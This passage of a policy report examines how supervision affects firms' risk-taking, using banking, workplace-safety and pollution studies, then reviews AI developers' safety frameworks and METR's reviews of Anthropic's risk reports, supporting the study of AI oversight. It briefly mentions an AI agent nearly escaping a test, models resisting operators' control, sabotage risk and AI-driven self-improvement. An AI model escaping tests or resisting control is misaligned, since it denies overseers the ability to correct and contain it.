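Lenders in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district, so the oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana in those years seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Leaving out Texas made almost no difference to the results. Commercial banks in the same five states had other supervisors and showed no such increase in risk. Hirtle and colleagues also cite two studies that found banks took more risk and earned less after a nearby supervisors' office closed.

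This study is the strongest of the five for judging whether good practice outlasts supervision, and its findings are discouraging. The lenders had been under federal supervision since the 1930s, yet many started taking more risk within months of losing it. However, Congress had only recently allowed most of these investments, in laws of 1980 and 1982, so the lenders had not had time to develop careful habits in making them. Their caution therefore failed to last in a new line of business, which is a concern for AI because developers take up new activities all the time.

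### Banks that change supervisors

Since the mid-1990s, healthy state-chartered banks in the United States have alternated between federal and state examiners every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5. The timetable does not depend on how a bank is doing, so *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) could compare each bank with itself under federal and state examiners, using data on 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010.

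On average, federal examiners rated banks about 0.1 points worse than state examiners did, which is a third of the normal variation in a single bank's ratings. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. As the two alternated, ratings therefore tended to get worse under federal examiners and recover under state examiners.

Under federal examiners, banks also held slightly more capital, reported more bad loans and made less profit. These effects were small, at 3% to 5% of a bank's normal variation. The rise in reported bad loans probably reflects more candid accounting, since a bank's lending is unlikely to get worse every time a stricter examiner arrives. Some of the changes began in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, which Agarwal and colleagues regard as a sign of window dressing.

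The study can detect changes that come and go with the examiner, but it can barely detect lasting ones. If a bank improved its lending after a federal examination and kept the improvement when the state examiners returned, its lending would look the same under both, and the comparison would show no effect.

The study also covers a case in which scrutiny fell. Banks used to have both kinds of examiner in every cycle, but once the examiners began alternating, the stricter one came only half as often. Over the next eight quarters, these banks got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans, compared with similar banks that had not changed systems.

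Leniency seems to have harmed banks. A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had been much tougher on it than state examiners. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap raised the likelihood by 40%. State examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently because they wanted to protect the local economy. States that spent more on training examiners were stricter, but the number of examiners per bank made no measurable difference. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter, so capture through the revolving door did not explain the leniency.

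### Inspections chosen by lottery

California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. Random selection makes the effect of inspections easier to measure, because inspectors often visit after an accident, when injuries would probably fall back to their usual level anyway. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. All belonged to firms with a single plant, according to Harvard, where Toffel works.

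In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or the firms' survival. The improvement was probably real, because these figures imply that the average cost of an injury fell by about 19%. If managers had only stopped reporting minor injuries, the average would have risen, since expensive injuries would have made up more of the total.

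The 9% is an average over the period after the inspection, so it does not show on its own whether the benefit lasted or faded. Either is plausible, since a guard bolted onto a saw will probably still be there in three years, while a rule about wearing goggles needs daily enforcement.

Random inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network involved in the project. Compliance rose only slightly. In a 2014 draft, Duflo and colleagues reported that the plants with extra inspections were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but the regulator was no more likely to find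 the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. Counts of visits and citations would therefore have overstated the programme's success.

The California experiment compared inspection with no inspection, while the Gujarat experiment added inspections at plants that were already being inspected. The penalties also differed. The 2014 estimates by Duflo and colleagues imply that the costs of regulation in Gujarat fell mostly on extremely dirty plants, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from another inspection. In Harrington's model, too, a company under low scrutiny has little reason to comply if inspectors don't fine it.

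When the Gujarat regulator chose its own targets, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues found that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This supports selective scrutiny better than the simulated triage of AI reports does, because it is based on how real plants and officials behaved. It is also the best field evidence for the discretion that Wills recommends. The regulator achieved this even though it knew rather little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

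Regulators could still check a random sample for overlooked problems with little loss in pollution reduction. If a targeted inspection reduces pollution three times as much as a random one, assigning a tenth of inspections at random lowers the total reduction by only about 7%.

### How long the effects lasted

| Study | How scrutiny changed | What researchers observed | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
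| Hirtle and colleagues | More for the largest banks in a district | 1991–2014, with the extra attention continuing | Benefits recurred, mainly in downturns |
| Kandrac and Schlusche | Nearly disappeared for two years, then returned | Lending before and after the loss, and failures up to 1990 | Caution faded within months, and the resulting losses lasted for years |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Changed hands every 12 or 18 months | 1996–2010 | Small effects, partly reversed at each change |
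| Levine and colleagues | A random inspection | Average injuries and costs afterwards | Improved, but the average cannot show fading |
| Duflo and colleagues | Twice as many inspections | Plants assigned the higher rate | Little improvement to preserve |

None of these studies shows a firm keeping a better practice for years after scrutiny eased. In the two studies where scrutiny fell, some of the good behaviour declined too. The California study is the most encouraging because injuries fell after the inspector had left, but a firm that has been inspected once may expect another inspection.

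The results fit the idea that safeguards built into equipment or software outlast those that depend on people's daily decisions. A lender decides every week which loans to make and how honestly to value them, and each decision is a chance to take more risk. But none of the five studies directly compared the two kinds of safeguard.

The harm from a lapse can also last much longer than the lapse. The savings and loan supervisors were absent for a little over two years, but the lenders' bad loans were still causing failures at the end of the decade. If an AI developer neglected security for a few months, thieves could steal a model that no later inspection would recover.

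### What carries over to AI developers

These studies compared hundreds or thousands of firms, but only about ten developers received the AI Office's safety questions. Suppose officials inspected five of them closely and left the other five alone, and that each group would normally have 20 serious incidents a year. If inspections prevented 9% of incidents, as they did injuries in California, the inspected group would have about 18 a year, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Researchers would need about 1,850 incidents in the uninspected group, or more than 90 years of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If inspections halved incidents, they would need only 47, which would take a little over two years. These figures assume that incidents are independent and that the developers are otherwise alike, so the real wait would probably be longer.

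AI supervision could therefore be as useful as California's safety inspections even if nobody could prove it from incident counts. But a small, statistically uncertain drop in incidents would not show that supervision works.

Bank failures were too rare for Hirtle and colleagues to use, so they measured bad loans and unsteady profits instead. AI disasters are also rare, and supervisors could use near misses in the same way, but they would first have to agree on what counts as one. Banks count a loan as bad once it is 90 days overdue, and they report the total every quarter. No comparable definition exists for an AI agent that almost escaped from a test. The method won't be much use until officials have settled the definitions and collected data for several years.

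The finding that firms take more risk when supervisors disappear should also apply to AI, because it requires only that the risk is profitable and that somebody else bears much of the loss. Deposit insurance shifted much of the loss away from the savings and loan associations, and the worst harms from AI would fall mostly on people outside the companies developing it. Kandrac and Schlusche found that better-capitalised lenders increased their risk as much as weaker ones, so the finding should extend to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have more to lose than the many lenders that were nearly insolvent.

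The size of the effect in banking does not carry over to AI developers. Insured depositors had little reason to care what their bank did with their money, whereas a developer's customers may leave after a scandal. But a developer can also take on risk faster, because it can switch off a safeguard in a day, while a bank needed time to find borrowers for risky projects.

The AI Office can't count on borrowing trained staff as bank supervisors could in 1986, when 250 people in other districts could review a Texas loan file as easily as one from their own district. It has no other districts to draw on and already struggles to hire experts. The banking evidence also suggests that training matters more than the number of staff, though this evidence comes from comparing American states that already had a working examination system.

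Window dressing is very likely to be a problem in AI. The banks did it knowing only roughly when the stricter examiner was coming, whereas developers know the dates of their regular reports. Developers could also prepare faster than the banks, by moving staff or computing power to safety work for a few weeks. Officials can make this harder by asking at irregular times for records from earlier dates. If they ask in June how a company handled an alert in March, the company can no longer improve its handling of the alert, although it can still falsify the record.

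AI supervisors will probably disagree with each other more than bank supervisors do. Federal and state bank examiners differed most over the quality of a bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on judgment, and assessing an AI developer's safeguards is mostly judgment. Officials in Brussels, California and New York may well reach different conclusions about the same company, which will quote the most favourable one. State examiners were lenient in hard times, and the European Commission could be too, since it also has an industry to promote.

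The Gujarat result applies only partly to AI. Officials oversee so few AI developers that they mainly have to choose which subjects to inspect, not which companies. Their judgment will probably still work better than random selection, but the advantage may be much smaller than the threefold one in Gujarat. A factory that polluted heavily last year is probably still doing so, while a developer's most dangerous model may be only a month old. Choosing a share of inspections at random is therefore more valuable in AI than in pollution control.

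The reassuring evidence about costs is the hardest to apply to AI. Closely watched banks stayed profitable, and inspected workplaces in California kept their staff. But a bank can usually spend an extra month on a loan review without losing its place in the industry, while an AI developer that delays a release by a month may lose customers to a rival. The California firms were also small, single-plant businesses inspected for known hazards. The cost of supervising AI developers will depend on how often officials delay releases and whether competitors face the same delays, and neither factor has a counterpart in the two studies.

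The AI Office could produce better evidence by comparing subjects within each company. Ten developers and eight subjects, such as model theft, privacy and misuse by hackers, would give 80 pairs. The Office could randomly choose 40 for close questioning in one year, stop asking about 20 of them the next year, and then check which safeguards the companies had kept. Random selection can still take risk into account. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a trial, by the same team as the California study, of a federal programme that targets workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The AI comparison would understate the benefit if questions about one subject made a company more careful about the others. Officials also could not responsibly choose at random whether to check safeguards against biological weapons, so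 the experiment would have to cover only risks that they could safely ignore for a year.

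## When required risk-management plans change practice and when they become paperwork

California requires a large AI developer to write a safety framework and follow it, but the company decides most of what the framework promises, so officials judge it largely by its own standard. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examined older laws of this kind, mostly in food safety and the chemical industry. Some of these laws seem to have made firms safer, but others may have produced little more than paperwork.

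### Requiring a firm to plan

To make meat safer, a government can require a particular refrigerator, limit the bacteria in the finished product, or require each meat plant to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them. The third approach is called management-based regulation. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to examine each stage of production for hazards, identify the points where they can remove or reduce them, and set their own limit for each point. They must monitor those points, keep records, and correct the cause whenever they exceed a limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records but don't approve the plan in advance.

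Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to be most useful when two simpler ones fail. Limits on results work badly if officials can't measure the results cheaply. For instance, inspectors can't see or smell most dangerous bacteria, and a plant sometimes must ship fresh meat before test results arrive. Rules about equipment work badly if firms differ a lot or their technology keeps changing.

AI safety frameworks are a form of management-based regulation. AI easily meets the first condition because a model that makes a catastrophe slightly more likely may look the same on launch day as one that doesn't. The leading developers are few and build rather similar products, so AI meets the second condition mainly because the technology changes so fast.

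Having few developers to supervise also makes it easier for officials to get involved early. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which has less money for the task, checks American processors' plans afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer see more reason for early involvement when nobody can specify a good plan beforehand and firms have reasons to hide what they know. Both conditions apply to AI. The AI Office could probably read ten draft frameworks a year, whereas American chemical regulators could never have read draft plans for more than 25,000 sites. The danger is that a developer would later use the Office's approval as a defence.

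### When a company would rather not look

Writing a plan and carrying it out are separate decisions, and a company may need a push for either. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, planning costs C, and carrying out the plan is then worth M to the company. M can be negative, and the company learns its value only by planning. The expected penalty is P₁ for not planning and P₂ for planning but not acting. The company will act on its plan if

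M > −P₂

and it will plan in the first place if

E(M) − C > −P₁

where E(M) is what it expects the results of planning to be worth.

Suppose planning costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of revealing a way to save $1 million. E(M) is $100,000, so the company will plan even if no law requires it. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that officials would make the company spend $2 million to fix. E(M) falls to minus $100,000. Including the cost of planning, the company expects to lose $150,000, so it would prefer not to plan.

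A law that punishes companies only for ignoring their own findings can therefore lead them to find less. For this company to plan again, the expected penalty for not planning has to exceed $150,000, which requires a fine of more than $1.5 million if officials catch one offender in ten. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned of the same temptation in AI, so a supervisor needs to check how thorough a developer's tests were as well as what it did about the results.

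Officials need to enforce only the planning if good plans usually pay for themselves. Coglianese and Lazer think officials need to enforce both planning and action in most cases. AI safety is very likely one of these cases, because thorough testing costs money and the results may delay a product.

### Evidence from laws that require plans

American food became safer after the new rules took effect in 1997 and 1998. The share of meat samples with *Salmonella* fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illness from the seven kinds of bacteria that health officials tracked fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the plans themselves were poor. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, it found significant violations at 44, and 42 of those had not completed their hazard analysis.

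An incomplete plan may still deal with the worst hazards, which would explain why contamination fell. But the department also set limits for *Salmonella* and tested for it, so the plans alone may not account for the drop. The figures also compare only the years before and after the change, with no comparison group of plants exempt from the rules.

Other encouraging figures are weaker evidence than they look. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the federal rule requiring chemical firms to plan against accidents that could hurt workers dates from 1992, halfway through that period, and a similar rule to protect the public dates from 1996.

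Massachusetts's law on toxic chemicals gives clearer evidence about the effect of planning because it requires little else. Firms that use large amounts must study how the chemicals move through their plants and look for ways to use less. A planner authorised by the state must certify the plan, but the firm doesn't have to carry it out and the public cannot read it. Even so, about 80% of the plants in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Toxic emissions in the state fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999, more than the national average, but many other New England states without comparable laws also beat the average.

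Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without planning laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and also found strong evidence that these programmes can affect releases.

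These two studies are the best evidence that a planning duty can change what firms do. Some of the changes are likely to last, because a plant that has replaced a toxic solvent with a cheaper and safer one has little reason to switch back. But firms will probably find fewer such improvements with each new round of planning. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash think the approach deserves more use but doubt that its results are large or reliable enough to make it the main form of environmental protection.

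The first framework an AI developer writes may reveal inexpensive improvements, such as starting to read alerts that nobody was reading. The results from Massachusetts provide much less evidence about expensive improvements. A firm there could include a costly project in its plan and never carry it out, and an AI developer required only to plan could do the same with a safeguard that customers dislike.

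### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies set their own targets and reported their progress in an annual self-assessment signed by the chief executive. The association did not require outside verification of the reports, and it had expelled nobody for falling short.

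In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's emissions by the toxicity of the chemicals, then compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size making similar products.

Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved no faster than other companies, and in some of the statistical models they improved more slowly. The rest of the industry improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that membership partly hides poor performance, because outsiders find it harder to tell a careful company from a careless one when all members adopt the same code.

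The slower improvement may not be real. It disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, though that test was weak because few companies joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The programme also covered more than emissions, so it could have prevented accidents without affecting this measure.

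Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. If local regulators in New Jersey make Dow Chemical clean up a plant there, joining the programme then costs Dow less, so Dow becomes more likely to join. Nothing has directly changed at its Louisiana plant, so if that plant then pollutes less than similar plants whose owners didn't join, the programme may be the reason.

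They applied this idea to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee, which they used as a stand-in for pollution per unit of output. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised the toxicity of a plant's air pollution by 7% to 9%. The average plant was improving by about 6% a year, so joining would have offset roughly a year of that improvement. The method makes the questionable assumption that Dow's engineers don't carry what they learn in New Jersey to Louisiana. But such learning would make the programme look better than it was.

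The White House accord of September 2026 carries no penalties either, so these results are a reason to expect little from it. The AI Act backs the EU's Code, so the American nuclear industry may be a better comparison for it. That industry's association inspected power plants and twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered one shutdown. King and Lenox cite a study that describes this programme as highly successful, and suspect that the regulator's power to punish is part of the reason.

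*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which American industrial plants kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if the plants had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

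This result is awkward for a supervisor because the companies that most need to change are the ones whose promises are least reliable. Plants that volunteer promises may already intend to improve, which may partly explain the result. The same doubt applies to commitments that a developer offers the Commission to close a case, though those are legally binding.

### How a document becomes proof

A company can end up with a useless plan without anyone intending it. Suppose a law requires a developer to give its risk staff "appropriate" resources. Nobody at the company knows how much that is, so it appoints a head of risk, who hires a few people and writes a policy. An official who cannot judge whether the models are safe can still check that the policy has all the required chapters. Other companies hear that the policy passed and copy it. After a few years, lawyers advise their clients that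 having a risk office and a policy like this is enough to comply, and a judge who needs a standard may accept the lawyers' view.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described this process in American employment. Civil rights law banned discrimination without defining it precisely, so employers created equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, which courts gradually came to treat as signs of fair treatment. Kimberly Krawiec, a legal scholar, argued that corporate compliance programmes can reduce a company's liability without reducing its misconduct. Michael Power, who studies accounting, explained why audits often do little to stop this. Auditors find it easier to examine a company's system of controls than the activity it is supposed to control, so they may approve a well-organised system even when the activity is dangerous.

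American food inspections show how required plans can become paperwork. Officials visited fish processors once a year and examined one product line at each. On about half the visits that line wasn't running, so they could review only the paperwork. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, but most of these inspectors had trained to look at and smell carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Two of the largest inspection offices estimated that reviewing all the plans in their areas would take up to five more years.

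A firm that expects this kind of review also has a reason to leave hazards out of its plan. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find on their own, especially if it is expensive to fix. Management-based regulation relies on firms knowing more about their hazards than regulators do, which also makes it possible for firms to hide them.

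But paperwork can also help people inside a company who want to reduce risk. A researcher at an AI developer might think that a two-day test for hacking ability is too short. Without a legal duty, the researcher can only offer an opinion, which a manager can overrule to meet the launch date. If the researcher has to sign an assessment that goes to the AI Office, a manager who insists on the two-day test has to ask the researcher to sign a misleading document. The researcher also has a reason to demand data that another team would otherwise keep to itself.

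Planning can uncover changes that help the company, which managers may overlook because searching takes time and most searches find nothing. The Massachusetts projects support this argument. There is less evidence that paperwork gives risk staff more authority. The study of the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district found no sign in the banks' filings that closer supervision had given risk staff more authority. At a single AI developer, the same document could strengthen the researcher's position this year and, three years later, be a form that an assistant fills in. Whether that happens depends largely on whether anyone outside the company reads the document carefully enough to notice the change.

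### Yearly risk assessments by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest recent precedent for the duties of AI developers. It requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and then reduce them. These risks include illegal content and harm to children, elections and public health. Companies must also make an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks. Each company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and publishes the reports afterwards.

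In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission opened an early case against the company because it had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The duty to assess risks changed the product, but only after the Commission intervened.

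The Commission needed more evidence when the document existed but seemed inadequate. In July 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that the shopping platform Temu had broken the Act. In the Commission's view, Temu had based its risk assessment on general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace. Officials could check the assessment against a mystery-shopping exercise, which had found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys.

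The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for the misleading design of X's blue check marks, defects in its public database of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to data. None of these violations concerned the quality of a risk assessment, and officials can prove them without deciding how much risk is acceptable. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, it will punish missing documents and late reports long before it punishes a weak safety framework, and companies will focus on submitting complete documents on time.

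Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors have a reason to be slightly more lenient than government inspectors, because they want to keep their clients. The supervisor then has to check both whether the company complied and whether the auditor missed violations it should have caught. Outside evaluators of AI models have a similar incentive to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them.

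### Telling a working plan from a paper one

The most direct check is to compare the plan with what the company did. An official could list what a developer's framework required before each of its last five releases, then ask for the original test records, the date of each result, and the messages in which managers approved the launch. If staff finished the risk assessment three days after the company told customers the model was coming, the assessment probably had little influence on the decision. The dates of files and messages are harder to alter than a report, especially if the official also asks business partners when they learned of the launch.

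Officials should also look for decisions that the plan changed. If a plan that people take seriously would delay or alter one launch in five, the chance that ten launches in a row would go ahead unchanged is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A plan that exists only on paper would change none of them, so ten unchanged launches are about nine times as likely with that kind of plan. After three launches the ratio is only about two, so officials should not draw conclusions from a company's first year.

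The one-in-five figure is invented. A careful developer might also fix problems so early that its final assessments never find any, so officials should count changes made during training and testing as well. They should also ask what the company gave up to make each change, because a company that knows changes are counted could delay a minor release by a week just to have one to report.

Interviews can show whether people use the plan. An official might separately ask a test engineer, a product manager and the executive who approved the last launch which result would have stopped it. If the plan works, their answers should roughly match each other and the written plan. If the engineer has never read the plan and the manager refers every question to the legal department, the plan is probably paperwork. These interviews work better without the company's lawyers in the room and with protection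 for employees who give unwelcome answers.

Some parts of a plan matter only in an emergency, which may never happen while officials are watching. In food plants, inspectors had to rely on the firm's records of such events. A supervisor of AI developers could run a drill instead. Officials could tell the company on a Thursday afternoon to act as if a test had just shown that a model due for release on Monday could break into hospital networks. They would watch whom the staff call, whether anyone has authority to stop the launch, and how long the company takes to withdraw the model from customers who already have it.

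None of these checks would catch a hazard that the company left out of its plan. To find such hazards, officials need their own tests and their own list of hazards, drawn from incidents at other developers and from outside researchers. The Department of Agriculture sampled meat for *Salmonella* without relying on the plants' records, and the mystery shoppers on Temu worked similarly. The AI Office could test one model from each developer every year for a hazard that the developer's report describes as negligible.

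## How AI developers' safety practices have changed under public rules

AI developers wrote safety plans before any law required them, so their current practices can be compared with earlier ones. Model developers' duties under EU law began to apply in August 2025, California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. Almost all the evidence comes from documents the companies published or from outsiders they gave access to.

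### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

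A zero meant the company had published nothing that earned a point. It may still have had good security, which companies have reasons not to describe in detail. The study therefore measures openness better than practice. But outsiders had no other way to check the promise, so a company could have stopped keeping it without them noticing.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. A list that METR published in February 2025 includes frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries and found them weak, with scores from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion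 would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks included a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, which covered testing by the US government's institute. This voluntary testing has continued through a change of president and two changes of the institute's name, although no law requires it. Britain's loss of access in September 2026 showed how easily such an arrangement can be interrupted.

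### What the transparency and safety indices measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40 in December 2025. The 2025 average is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because that edition added questions about training data, usage and monitoring, as well as companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, so the choice of companies has a large effect on the average.

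The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, asks a panel of experts to give AI companies letter grades for safety. Between July and December 2025, Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind rose from C− to C. The institute used 33 indicators in July and 35 in December, so a rise of a third of a grade may not mean much.

Both December editions came out before California's law took effect and eight months before the EU could impose fines. They are a useful baseline if their publishers also score later editions by the 2025 criteria.

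### Safety frameworks after 2025

Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, a few days after revising the framework. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the revised version gave general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 framework was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

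A bigger change came in February 2026, when version 3 of the framework dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, regardless of what rivals did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The framework now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were advancing rapidly.

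The other two companies had already said that their safeguards might depend on what rivals did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It committed to first confirming that the risk had changed, announcing the adjustment, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

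These clauses could affect whether companies will keep a safeguard that hurts their business, since all three now have a written excuse to drop one when a competitor does. The excuse has some merit, because a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. That risk is also a good argument for binding rules, which apply to competitors as well.

Other parts of the frameworks became more demanding. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added the risk of a model resisting its operators' control and extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments. Anthropic's new version requires regular risk reports. The companies now promise to examine and disclose more, but they are less firm about what would make them stop.

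California's law fits this pattern because it could require Anthropic to explain its February change but could not prevent it. The law also gives companies' lawyers a reason to promise less, since companies must follow their own frameworks. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the California law and kept its more ambitious policy as a voluntary document. An official who enforced only the compliance framework could not hold Anthropic to its most important promises.

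### Anthropic's risk reports and METR

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports began before California's law took effect. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible obligations under the company's own policy. METR reviewed it in October 2025 and reviewed later reports in March, May, October and November 2026.

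The reviews have been substantive. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claims about the risk from AI doing AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

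By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for this risk, according to the list of policy changes in its *Risk Report* (2026). The threshold is now the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one year, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). By the time AI reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

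In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

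The public statement was defensible because it matched the central estimate, but it left out the company's own doubt, which mattered more to readers than the difference between 1.97 and 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

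That review was part of a much deeper study of the company. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR examined internal test scores, computing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

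The interval is so wide that nobody can say when the company passed exactly two. A threshold like this should include how likely a crossing must be before the safeguards are due. If a 30% chance were enough, Anthropic's own private report might have settled in August whether they were due.

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

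Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder for others to check. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show rivals how to go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis, including where it stood relative to its policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the study but urged Congress to demand the full version.

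McCandlish's argument is a reasonable case for keeping the evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a supervisor, who can read a document without publishing it. This is one of the clearest cases for the confidential access that Wills and Bennett recommend.

METR is better placed than most private evaluators to resist pressure. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although developers give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The terms of its reviews still depend on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's trust, which helps choose the company's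 board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

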